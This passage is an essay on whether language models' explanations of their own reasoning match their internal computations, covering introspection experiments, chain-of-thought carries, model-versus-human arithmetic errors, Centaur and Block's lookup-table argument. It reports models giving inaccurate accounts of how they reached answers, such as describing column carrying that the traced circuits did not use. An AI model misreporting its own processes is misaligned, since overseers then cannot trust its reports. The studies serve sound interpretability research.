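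*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) summarises the main objections that several groups have since raised to this interpretation. Models are much better at detecting that something happened than at identifying what it was. In some set-ups, the intervention itself makes them more likely to answer yes. Models also cannot reliably distinguish a change to their activations from an odd input, so they may only be reacting to an anomaly without identifying where it arose.

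Ferrara also ran his own large test on eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. He altered the activations in some runs but not others, then asked the models whether anything had changed. Their reports separated the two kinds of run with a score of 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A probe on the activations detected the interventions with 95.8 per cent accuracy in one model and 75.0 per cent in another, so the information was present in the networks. After further training on this task, a model correctly classified all 100 unaltered runs and all 100 runs altered with directions absent from that training. Ferrara concludes that the models fail at putting the internal state into words. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but stated lower confidence when he had altered its activations.

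These results are compatible with Lindsey's. Ferrara leaves the question open for larger and closed models, and Lindsey found that success depended on both the model and its training. Versions with only pre-training did no better than chance in his tests. The two studies suggest that training can make a model's reports depend on its internal states, that ordinary training does this poorly, and that the most capable models Lindsey tested had a weak form of this dependence.

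Even a reliable path of this kind would not be enough for a model to explain how it did a sum. To detect a strong, unexpected concept, the model needs one fact about its internal state. To explain how it reached 95, it would have to report several parallel steps and find words for steps that no textbook names. The title of a July 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, suggests a possible distinction between states a model can report and states it can't. "Global workspace" is a term from theories of human consciousness for a limited store whose contents are available to the rest of the mind, including speech. If networks have something similar, a planted concept might enter it while a lookup table for last digits does not. Nobody appears to have tested that for addition.

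### Training a model to describe itself

If models explain badly because training never compares explanations with computations, then adding the comparison should help. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried this with Llama-3.1-8B. They used interpretability tools to find the right answers to three types of question, then trained models to give those answers in words:

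- What kind of text activates a given feature?
- What would the model say if someone replaced a particular activation with one from another prompt?
- Would the answer change if someone deleted a particular part of the input, such as a hint?

The last question concerns exactly what the explanations in the cue experiments left out.

Li and colleagues had another language model grade the descriptions of features against reference descriptions, and they converted the grades to a 0–100 scale. Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.1 without training on the task, even when the researchers took the best of five attempts, and 76.2 with training. Copying the description of the most similar feature in the training data scored 58.5, so the model had learned more than a list of examples.

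Li and colleagues also tested whether a model has an advantage in explaining itself by training other models to describe the same features of Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model from the same family, scored 74.1 after extra training to translate the smaller model's activations into its own format. The gap grew when the models had to explain whole activations instead of single features, a task none of them had been trained on. On this task, which used a different measure, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7 when explaining itself, Llama-3.1-70B scored 33.8 and Qwen3-8B scored 21.1.

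But Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the target, did as well as the target, Llama-3.1-8B, scoring 77.0 on features and 49.3 on activations. A better explanation of the advantage than the two being the same model is that the explainer's activations resemble the target's, so it can read them almost as its own. Li and colleagues report that explainers do better as this similarity increases.

They also point out that they kept the target model fixed and trained a copy. Training changed the copy's parameters, so strictly speaking it describes the network it used to be. In these tasks, the researchers also give the explainer the feature or activation to describe. A user who asks "how did you get that?" doesn't supply one, so the model would have to find the relevant activations itself.

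Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, generalise the approach. They argue that developers should train models so that what they say about themselves matches what they do. They distinguish training that changes the descriptions to fit the behaviour from training that changes the behaviour to fit the descriptions. In the case of the sum, the first would teach the model to say that it had estimated the size and looked up the last digit. The second would teach it to carry the one, which would make its original explanation true.

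### Steps written before the answer

The explanation of 36 + 59 came after the answer and could not have affected it. Steps that a model writes before answering can affect the answer, because later forward passes take them as input. If a later pass uses a written "carry 1" to work out the next column, the written carry is part of the computation.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studies both the written and the unwritten carry in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct when it adds numbers of two, four or six digits. The model is open, and its developers have released versions from each stage of its training. The study covers three of these versions: after training on example answers, after training on preferences between answers, and after a last stage that rewards verifiably correct answers.

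Probes could read the carry into each column from the activations about equally well in the earliest and final versions. Dalton then tried to change the carry, using pairs of sums that differ in whether a carry enters a particular column, chosen so that changing it should alter only one digit of the answer. One method learned which part of the activations to swap between the two sums. It produced exactly the predicted answer in 1 of 64 test pairs for the earliest version and 8 of 64 for the final one. Plain activation patching, which replaced the activations at the eight tokens just before the column's calculation, never succeeded.

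A network may not use a value that a probe can read but nobody can change. In the models that Merin (2026) tested in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, every word or digit that Merin varied in a question, even an irrelevant colour word, left a trace at the last position of the prompt. A carry depends entirely on the digits in the question, so a probe that seems to read a computed carry might be reconstructing it from traces of the digits.

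Even a value that the network computed can be readable in places where it has no effect. Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country in which a given city lies, without letting it write the country. At the last position of the prompt, the country was readable with at least 92 per cent accuracy from layer 12 onwards, but swapping all the activations there did not change the answer. At an earlier position, the same information did affect the answer. That effect supports the two-step route, from Dallas through Texas to Austin, that Lindsey and colleagues found.

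Dalton's swaps may have failed for other reasons. The network may spread the carry over many positions, or store it in a form that these methods don't capture. The model may also have already written the carry down, so that a later pass could recover it from the text and changing a few activations near the end would have little effect.

The written carries had some influence. Dalton blocked the model from attending to chosen parts of its chain of thought and let it continue. Hiding the line that applies a carry disturbed the digit in that column no more than hiding a random line. The line before the one that applies the carry usually states the same carry, so the model still had access to it. Hiding both lines caused more errors in the final version than hiding a random pair, but in the earliest version the difference was within the margin of error. Hiding both also disturbed other digits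 and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so some of the damage was unrelated to the carry.

The usefulness of the written steps depended on the training stage. Only the final version was significantly more accurate when it wrote out its steps, by 6.2 percentage points among the problems it completed both with and without them, but its gain was not significantly larger than the earliest version's. When Dalton gave each version's written steps to the other two, all three were most accurate with the steps from the final version. Training seems to have improved the steps the model writes for itself. When Dalton kept the text fixed and hid the lines that apply a carry, the predictions of the two later versions changed more than those of the earliest. The pattern was the same for lines about borrowing in subtraction, but the versions differed less.

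Merin contrasts written and unwritten steps more sharply, using two-step problems where the model must find one number to work out another. When the model wrote the intermediate number, changing the number's representation at the written digit altered the final answer in 81 per cent of pairs. When the model had to answer directly, Merin replaced all the activations at the five positions between the intermediate equation and the answer, at every layer. If those positions carried the intermediate result, the answer should have changed to match the replacement, but it did so in only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of pairs. Replacing the activations at one of the original numbers produced the expected change in 88 to 90 per cent. The model therefore does not seem to work out the intermediate number early and store it when answering directly, but it does read the number back when it has written it down.

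So a carry in a chain of thought is better evidence of how a model reached its answer than a carry in a later explanation. The cosine problem shows that this evidence is limited. The model wrote 0.8 before its final answer, and multiplying 0.8 by 5 does give 4. But a step can affect what follows even if the model didn't get it the way it claims. To detect this, researchers have to test where the step came from as well as how it affects what follows.

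### People misreport too

Humans are an imperfect standard for self-report. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their judgements, and instead explain their judgements with plausible theories. Ferrara cites this research tradition as a precedent for his own results, noting that people can invent accounts of their mental processes and can fail to notice when an experimenter has swapped the outcome of a choice they made.

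The swapped choice resembles Lindsey's "bread" experiment. In both, someone changes what the subject seems to have decided. Opus 4.1 disowned the inserted word by default, so in that example the model did better than people sometimes do. But the two tasks are very different, and "bread" was obviously out of place.

People's and models' explanations are most alike in where they come from. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, someone who explains a choice may be drawing on general ideas about why people make such choices, and an onlooker could do that equally well. According to Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku also explains its addition by drawing on general knowledge of how people add. This is why Ferrara requires a model's report to beat the guess of an observer who sees only the visible output. "I carried the 1" would fail that test, because anyone who saw "36 + 59 = 95" could have written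 it.

The comparison is less straightforward for arithmetic. Adults may add 36 and 59 by carrying, by adding 60 to 36 and subtracting 1, or by starting from the tens. Someone who reports carrying could be wrong about that sum, and a researcher would need response times or error patterns to find out. But the person learned to carry as a sequence of deliberate steps and can do it on request. Claude 3.5 Haiku can presumably also carry if it writes out the columns, so its explanation, like a mistaken person's, described a method it could have used.

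A person who carries a digit when adding, on paper or in their head, usually notices doing it. Nisbett and Wilson's argument is about processes that happen without such steps, and a single forward pass is more like those, or like recognising a face, than like column addition. Many people could truthfully say they "just know" that 6 + 9 is 15. Claude 3.5 Haiku could have said something similar about its answer of 95, but it described a procedure instead. The model's counterpart to deliberate steps is its chain of thought, and the evidence that those written steps influence its answers is better but still partial.

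Researchers can also check a model's account of itself much more thoroughly than a person's. Ferrara observes that an experimenter can't set a particular internal representation in a human participant and then ask about it. Researchers do this routinely with networks, and the correct answers it yields can serve as training data, as they did for Li and colleagues. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 failed a test against its computation, and nobody can yet run that test on a person's account.

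## Comparing models with human data: errors, strategies and predictions

Psychologists infer how people calculate from how long they take, which mistakes they make and what they say they did. This evidence is less direct than an attribution graph, but psychologists have been collecting it for more than fifty years, and it is a fairer standard for judging a model's arithmetic than the schoolbook algorithm.

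### How people add in their heads

Adults seem to remember most one-digit sums instead of working them out. *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic* traces this view to a study by Groen and Parkman. First-graders took about 410 milliseconds longer for each unit of the smaller number, as they would if they counted up from the larger one (5 + 3 as "six, seven, eight"). Adults took only about 20 milliseconds longer per unit, which seemed too fast for counting, so Groen and Parkman proposed that adults retrieve the answer from memory. *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* sets out a rival view, in which years of practice turn silent counting into a quick automatic scan, so someone who "just knows" that 6 + 9 is 15 might still be running a procedure.

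People are slower and less accurate on some one-digit arithmetic problems than on others. In *Arithmetic on Your Phone*, Zimmerman, Shalom and colleagues (2016) collected more than 90,000 answers from 513 players of a mobile game. According to their fitted trends, a player takes about 2.2 seconds to enter the answer to 2 + 3 and gets it wrong 2 per cent of the time. For 7 + 8 the figures are 3.4 seconds and 5.6 per cent, and for 7 × 8 they are 4.4 seconds and 13 per cent. Doubles such as 4 + 4 and multiplications by 5 are easier than other problems of similar size. One explanation for the difficulty of large problems, described in *The neural bases of the multiplication problem-size effect across countries*, is that people practise them less and associate them with several answers, so that 8 × 6 brings up 56 as well as 48.

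People usually do bigger sums in several steps. Neth and Payne (2025) describe some of the shortcuts in *Decade effects in mental addition*. A person can do 6 + 7 by adding 4 to reach 10 and then adding the remaining 3, or do 48 + 25 by adding 50 and 25 and then subtracting 2. Carries make sums slower and more error-prone. In their own experiments, 21 students added lists of single digits in their heads, and the lists were easier when the running total landed on a round number. When the students could choose which of two digits to add first, they used the choice to reach round numbers.

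The same person also switches between methods. In the 1980s the psychologist Robert Siegler showed that children's average times could fit a single counting strategy even though each child counted on some problems and recalled the answers to others. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene has argued that people have separate systems for rough magnitude and for exact sums. Part of his evidence was a patient with brain damage who could no longer do very simple sums exactly but could still reject answers that were far off.

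### Which parts of the models' method look human

Set beside these findings, the addition that researchers have traced and probed in language models looks less alien than it does beside column addition.

| Part of the models' addition | Human counterpart |
|---|---|
| Lookup features for pairs of last digits, such as 6 and 9 | Close: adults seem to recall the same facts |
| A rough estimate of the total | Close: people can estimate without calculating exactly |
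| Estimate and last digit worked out in parallel, then combined | Weak: people can check an answer against an estimate, but standard accounts don't have them build the answer from one |
| Remainders for 2, 5, 10 and 100, each on its own circle | Mostly none, though people do notice last digits and odd or even numbers |
| A carry estimated as a continuous quantity | None in the methods people describe, which use whole carries |

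Most of the network's operations are familiar, but their combination is strange. A person keeps a running total and updates it step by step, whereas the network does everything in one forward pass. The traced circuits have no known equivalent of rounding 48 to 50 and then correcting for the extra 2.

Response time, the standard psychological measurement, is useless for a single forward pass because the network does the same amount of computation for 2 + 3 as for 7 + 8. To compare models with people, researchers have to use errors, probabilities, or the number of tokens a model writes before it answers.

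### What a wrong answer can show

Mistakes can help show which method produced an answer, because different methods can give the same right answer but each tends to go wrong in its own way. When people get 6 × 8 wrong, they are more likely to say 42 or 54 than 47 or 49, although 47 and 49 are closer to 48. The most common kind of multiplication mistake among Zimmerman's players, at 43 per cent, was the correct answer to a neighbouring problem in the times table. *Language does arithmetic* attributes such mistakes to a memory that links related facts, so that 3 × 6 also activates neighbouring products. Someone who estimated 6 × 8 instead would give wrong answers near 48 and wouldn't favour numbers from the table.

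Similar mistakes can have different causes. *Spatial grounding of symbolic arithmetic* describes an experiment in which 8.8 per cent of people's answers to additions were too low by a multiple of ten and 2.8 per cent were too high by one. For a person, the obvious explanation is a forgotten carry. GPT-J's errors lean the same way, but carries don't seem to explain them, so a simple tally would make them look like forgotten carries. Researchers have to sort the errors by problem before they can infer much about the method behind them.

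### Close, and with the right parity

In *Close enough?* (October 2026), Bolton, Tilaye and Day studied the multiplication errors of five small open models. They gave the models 16,991 problems ranging from one digit by one digit to three digits by four, including every pair up to two digits by two and random samples of the larger sizes. Each prompt was just the problem and an equals sign, and a ten-token limit on answers left the models no room for written working. Accuracy ranged from 25.0 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B to 60.8 per cent for Qwen3.5-0.8B.

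Bolton and colleagues first tried the noisy-carry explanation that Wen and colleagues had proposed for addition, but it fitted the multiplication errors worse than a flat line did. They think this is because carries in multiplication are larger and more entangled. When two numbers are added, the carry into a column is never more than 1, but in 99 × 99 the tens column produces a carry of 17. Accuracy did fall as the number of carries rose, as it does when people add.

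Surprisingly, 92.7 per cent of the 3,542 tens digits that Qwen3.5-2B got wrong had the same parity as the correct digit (odd for odd, or even for even). Random wrong digits would match 44.4 per cent of the time, since four of the nine possible wrong digits share the correct digit's parity. The answers were also close, with an average error of 1.1 per cent. For 47 × 36 = 1,692, an answer of 1,672 would fit both patterns, as it is 1.2 per cent too low and has a 7 in place of the 9. In the highest columns, the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands, the parity pattern disappeared and most wrong digits were off by one.

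Bolton and colleagues suggest that the network tracks whether a digit is odd or even more reliably than it tracks the exact digit, which would fit the periodic number representations in other models. A more specific possibility is that the network tracks remainders after division by 20. A number's last digit and the parity of its tens digit determine this remainder, and the remainder of a product depends only on the remainders of its two factors. Feucht and colleagues found neurons with period 20 in Llama-3.1-8B, and a network with similar neurons could get the parity of the tens digit right but the digit itself wrong. This is a guess, because Bolton and colleagues studied only the outputs.

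Typical human slips are different. Answering 42 to 6 × 8 is an error of 12.5 per cent, and 42 is another entry in the multiplication table. Dropping a carry of 1 in long multiplication makes a digit wrong by one, which changes its parity. Neither slip would produce thousands of answers whose tens digit is wrong by an even amount.

This comparison is indirect, because Bolton and colleagues didn't test people and Zimmerman's data on errors come from one-digit problems. Few people could attempt 347 × 2,816 without paper. The parity effect also varies a lot between models, so Qwen3.5-2B's way of multiplying isn't how language models in general multiply. The effect was 69.5 per cent in Qwen3.5-0.8B, which got more answers right than the larger Qwen3.5 model, 67.9 per cent in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and at chance in the Llama and Gemma models. The Llama and Gemma models were also the least accurate,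 so their errors may be closer to guessing.

### Human mistakes on different puzzles

There are many more ways to go wrong on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) than in arithmetic. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compares the wrong answers of over 1,700 people with those of two open reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B.

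For each wrong answer, a language model edited a short program that implements the correct rule. An edited program was kept only if running it reproduced exactly that wrong answer. In one puzzle, for example, the solver should colour the least common shape red and the others blue. A program that picks the rightmost shape instead reproduces the most frequent human mistake. It works on the first two examples and fails on the third, so it is a plausible way to go wrong. The method found programs for about half of the human errors and 51 to 63 per cent of the models' errors.

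People and models made the same broad kinds of mistake. Both tended to follow rules simpler than the right one, and their most common error was relying on the wrong feature of the grid. LeGris and colleagues then trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors using the programs. The classifiers worked fairly well on GPT-OSS-120B with low or medium reasoning effort, scoring 0.68 to 0.77 (0.5 is chance). On the two configurations that solve more puzzles than people, they scored 0.57 to 0.63, which was not reliably better than chance.

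But people and models differed in which puzzles they got wrong. The rank correlation between people's success rates and each model's was only 0.30 to 0.34, while the model configurations correlated with each other at 0.49 to 0.82 (three of the four were the same model with different effort settings). So a strong model's individual wrong answers can look human even though its pattern of failures across puzzles does not. LeGris and colleagues also say that their programs describe the rule somebody applied, not how they arrived at it.

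Studies also compare the effort that models and people spend on each question. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compares the number of reasoning tokens a model writes with the time people take. For GPT-OSS-120B, the two were strongly correlated even after the analysis removed the effect of question length. Researchers disagree in print about an earlier result of this kind, by de Varda and colleagues, and about whether written reasoning measures anything like human effort. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that changing the reasoning budget of two GPT-OSS models did not change how well their token counts matched people's response times, and it calls token counts a coarse proxy. Even if models and people find the same questions hard, this is weak evidence that they follow the same steps, since a question that needs more steps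 will take longer by almost any method.

### Predicting people without working like them

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) built *Centaur*, a language model trained to predict human behaviour in psychology experiments. They converted 160 experiments into text, covering over 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants, and trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict each participant's choices. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained only small added components, with 0.15 per cent as many parameters as the original model.

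Each model's score was the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person actually made, so lower is better. On data from held-out participants, Centaur scored 0.44, the untuned Llama 0.58, and specialised cognitive models 0.56. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64, 56 and 57 per cent. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

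Centaur also predicted choices in experiments it had not been trained on. One replaced a familiar story about spaceships with one about magic carpets. Another added a third option to a gambling task that had two, and a third tested logical reasoning, which the training data had excluded. Centaur's uncertainty about each choice tracked people's response times better than the other models' did. To check that it hadn't just become good at predicting everything, Binz and colleagues used an experiment in which the task was to predict either people or an artificial agent with similar statistics. Centaur predicted the people correctly 64 per cent of the time and the agent 35 per cent of the time.

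Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, argue that predicting a person's next choice is much easier than behaving like a person. Suppose one of two options usually pays off for 50 rounds, and then the other one does. A model that always predicts that a person will repeat their last choice will be right on most rounds, because people rarely switch. But if the model has to play the game itself, with its own choices as the history, it will never switch from the first option.

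When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play this game by itself, it adapted weakly to the change, and in some runs not at all. The untuned Llama, which had been worse at prediction, behaved more like the reference, which in this task was a standard learning model rather than people. In another task from Centaur's training set, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur didn't show this pattern, although Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration in the same task. The two teams looked at different statistics, so both results could be right, but the criticism is serious for anyone who wants to use Centaur in place of human participants. Centaur also made far more errors than people on a card-sorting test outside its training set.

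Two other critiques concern what good predictions would prove. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. It argues that the same approach would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not a mind produced them, and that Centaur proposes no mechanism for how people think. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accuses Centaur's developers of assuming functionalism without defending it. Functionalism is roughly the view that what matters about a mind is what it does, not what it is made of. The first critique seems stronger, because training scored Centaur only on matching people's choices, so any internal method that matched them would have scored equally well.

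Centaur could still be useful. Namazova and colleagues point out that a simulator needn't explain anything, and that AlphaFold predicts protein shapes without modelling how proteins fold. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed psychological theories using Centaur in place of participants, and the researchers tested the theories on ten human experiments. According to the paper's title, such theories "can generalize to humans". That would be a good reason to try out ideas on Centaur, even if its internal steps are nothing like ours.

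### Imitating a particular thinker

Centaur predicts people in general, but in March 2026 Gu, Liu and colleagues tested whether a model can apply one individual's way of thinking to a new subject, in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* They collected papers by 217 AI researchers and split the introductions into background, motivation, approach and solution. A model then had to write the reasoning for a paper on the researcher's latest topic, with or without earlier papers on other topics to learn from. They changed the topic to stop the model from scoring well by copying familiar methods or phrases.

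Another language model graded the output from 1 to 5 on several points, including whether it kept the researcher's usual way of framing problems. Qwen-3 scored 3.51 on framing both with no earlier papers and with the researcher's own. Papers by somebody else lowered the score to 3.28, and papers by the same researcher on the new topic raised it to 4.07. Llama 3.1 showed the same pattern. The researcher's own papers slightly improved scores on two other measures, strategic preferences and avoiding approaches that the researcher had criticised.

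The models seem to have gained much more from the subject matter than from the researcher's habits of thought. The evidence is limited because a published introduction is a tidied account written for reviewers, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge, and the grader was itself a language model. A low score could mean that the model missed the researcher's way of thinking, or that introductions contain little of it.

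### Correct definitions, wrong uses

School exams rely on people making consistent mistakes. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions can expose the misunderstanding. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that exams written for people are valid tests of a model only if models misunderstand things in the ways people do. Otherwise a model can correctly answer questions that would prove understanding in a person and still get the concept wrong. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of legend.

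"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time, but often failed to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They were wrong on about 28 per cent of the questions asking whether an example fitted the concept (a rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 is the rate expected from guessing). They failed 40 per cent of the time when writing an example under given constraints, and 40 per cent of the time when editing one. GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote a verse that didn't follow it, and then correctly judged that the words didn't rhyme.

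Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give people the same 32 definitions and tasks they gave the models. Plenty of students can define the sunk cost fallacy and still fail to spot it in a story. The paper does include failures that Mancoridis and colleagues think nobody who understood the concept would make, and the rhyme example is convincing. But without a human control group, the failure rates show that a good definition is poor evidence of competence in these models, not how much poorer it is than in people.

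Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap between accurate prediction and knowledge of the underlying structure in physics. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, they trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet, and used software that searches for equations to find the law its answers implied. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The software found a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and some of the formulas didn't include the distance. When the same procedure started from the true masses, positions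 and velocities, it recovered Newton's law every time.

Part of the failure may be due to the task. A planet's mass barely affects its own orbit, so its positions give little information about that mass, which is one of the quantities in the formula. Failing to find gravity is also not in itself inhuman, because Kepler predicted orbits very well without a law of force, as Vafa and colleagues note. However, we would not expect Kepler to have used a new law for every batch of planets.

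The same paper also examined models trained on the board game Othello, which suggested legal moves about 90 per cent of the time. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to draw the board, it often got the pieces wrong, but the wrong board usually allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The network had kept enough information about the board to predict the next move. A person could make the same legal moves, but would normally work them out by looking at where the pieces are.

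### Whether newer models close the gaps

Newer models were more consistent than GPT-4o on one test but not on a broader one. Mancoridis and colleagues had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then judge it in a separate conversation. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is random, GPT-4o scored 0.64, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04. In the broader, automated test, models answered and then graded new questions on concepts they had seemed to understand. The reasoning models did no better there, with failure rates of 0.66 and 0.50, against 0.46 for GPT-4o. All of these models are more than a year old, so the figures no longer describe the best systems.

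On ARC, stronger models make mistakes that are harder to tell from people's. But they also solve more puzzles than people do, and the strongest now solve nearly all of them, which leaves fewer errors to compare. Bolton and colleagues' results suggest no simple trend in arithmetic, since the more accurate of the two Qwen3.5 models had the less distinctive errors. Nobody seems to have compared the newest models with people on the same problems while also tracing how the models solve them.

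### How far behaviour can take the comparison

If a model and a group of people get the same problems wrong in different ways, they are probably not using the same method. Getting them wrong in the same way is weaker evidence that they share a method, because different methods may lead to the same mistake on those problems.

Mismatches between model and human answers also need careful interpretation. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test in which a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that the character would expect chocolate, but in some versions it gave the same answer when the bag was transparent. Later researchers found that many such errors went away when the text spelled out what the situation implied, for example that someone holding a transparent bag can see what is in it. In those cases, the models had missed the implication, although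 the errors had looked like a failure to represent what other people believe.

Researchers also have to infer the human process. Psychologists still disagree about whether adults recall the answer to 6 + 9 or count very quickly, so in some cases there is no settled account of the human process to compare a model with.

Behaviour is most useful when a proposed mechanism predicts a particular mistake. A person who forgets to carry can be wrong by ten, but only on sums that involve a carry, while a network that makes a bad estimate can be wrong by ten on any sum. Answering 78 to 36 + 52, which has no carry, would therefore be an ordinary mistake for the network but a strange one for a person. An easy test would be to give people and models the same sums and compare their errors on those with and without a carry.

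## Whether the mechanism matters when the output is the same

Philosophers debated whether a difference in method matters long before language models existed. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether a machine can think with a test of whether it can pass for a person in typed conversation. He accepted that the test might unfairly fail a machine that did "something which ought to be described as thinking but which is very different" from what people do. But he wrote that we need not worry about this objection if a machine passed.

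### A machine that looks up every reply

The philosopher Ned Block thought that passing was not enough. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, attacks the idea that intelligence in conversation is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. His counterexample is an imaginary machine, which he builds in four steps:

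- Take every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour. English has a finite number of words, so the number of strings is enormous but finite.
- Keep the strings that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. A large team of programmers makes the selection, perhaps by asking what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say.
- Record these strings on tape.
- When the questioner types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the questioner types C, it finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues like this for the hour.

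The machine has a sensible reply to anything the questioner might say, so it fits the definition. Yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of the pun beforehand. He compares the machine to a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and plays each one's moves against the other. The moves are brilliant, but they show nothing about the player's own ability. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a position he calls psychologism.

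This claim is stronger than the familiar one that tests are incomplete. The machine would do well in every possible hour-long conversation, so no conversational test of an hour or less would expose it.

Block does not require an intelligent system to work as people do. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and behave just like us. Psychologists then discover that the Martians' minds use quite different methods, but he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. His argument rules out the tape machine's method and leaves room for many others. He admits that he can't say much about what the tape machine lacks, which he calls "richness" of processing, but he suggests that it may involve applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving.

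*Behaviorism and psychologism*, another reply to Block, contends that the machine's linguistic behaviour counts against it, rather than the nature of its processes. Block considers whether a machine with pre-recorded answers could be detected because it can't discuss this morning's news, and replies that a castaway couldn't discuss it either.

### The same ability by other means

The main opposing tradition began with Hilary Putnam in the 1960s. Putnam argued that an octopus can presumably feel pain although its brain is very unlike a mammal's, so pain can't be one particular kind of brain state. Philosophers use the term multiple realisability for the idea that different physical systems can have the same mental state or ability. Functionalists conclude that a state counts as pain, or as a belief, because of what causes it, which other states it leads to and what behaviour it produces. Block's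 *Troubles with Functionalism* associates Putnam with the simplest version, in which a mental state is a state of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer.

Functionalists hold that a mental state can occur in any material, but that two systems in the same mental state must share some causal organisation. A tape of prepared replies has almost none of that organisation, so a functionalist can agree with Block about his machine. Block quotes a more permissive view from Michael Dummett, who held that a Martian or robot that behaved in all the essential ways like a speaker of a language would know the language as truly as a human does, even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different.

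Functionalism alone doesn't determine how detailed the match between a language model's organisation and a person's has to be, and the verdict on the model depends on that. The state for the total 14 that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B plays much the same role as a person's thought that 6 and 8 make 14. At a more detailed level, the two differ, because the model reached that total through remainders represented on several circles, which people don't do.

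### The table would not fit

Many critics have objected that Block's machine is physically impossible, an objection Block anticipated. He assumed 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and about 100 sentences in an hour's conversation, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answered that the definition he was attacking is a claim about the concept of intelligence, so a counterexample only has to be logically possible.

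A program's size matters more to anyone interested in machines that somebody could build. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) sets out the argument that a small, efficient program that passed the Turing test could not have stored its replies, so we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. On this view, inferring a mind from a compact program is much more plausible than inferring one from good conversation alone. The paper calls this reply to the sceptics "extremely interesting" but takes no position on whether compactness could determine if a program has a mind.

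Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, calculated how quickly a conversation would expose a machine that relies on memorised replies. He took an estimate that the universe can hold 10¹²⁰ bits of information and increased it to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe. English carries about one bit per character, so each extra character doubles the number of possible conversations. After about 670 characters (about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech), there are more than 10²⁰⁰ possible conversations, too many for any table to cover. A later calculation, described in *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), reduced the limit to a few seconds.

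A judge can only try a few of these conversations, so Shieber also calculated how much a judge can infer from a sample. Suppose a machine would reply sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations. The chance that it replies sensibly in more than three-quarters of k conversations drawn at random is below e^(−k/16). For 1,000 conversations, that is less than 1 in 10²⁷. If a machine passes, it almost certainly has a general capacity to reply sensibly, which no table could provide.

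Shieber agrees with Block that the tape machine is logically possible, but his argument shows that no real system can converse freely for an hour by lookup alone. The argument doesn't rule out lookup for small tasks. A modern network has ample room to store the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, so researchers had to look inside Claude 3.5 Haiku to find out whether it had memorised them.

### Between the table and the algorithm

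*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) describes a lookup table as a way of using memory to minimize computation. A general algorithm stores only a few rules but does more work on each problem. A set of heuristics falls between the two, and counting the facts each method has to store shows roughly where.

The schoolbook addition algorithm needs 200 facts, one for each pair of digits with and without a carry. A network that combined a rough total with an exact last digit could use a table of 100 last-digit facts plus a table of sums of numbers rounded to the nearest five. For numbers below 100, there are 21 rounded values, so the second table would cover 441 pairs.

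| Method | Facts for two numbers below 100 | Facts for two numbers below 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
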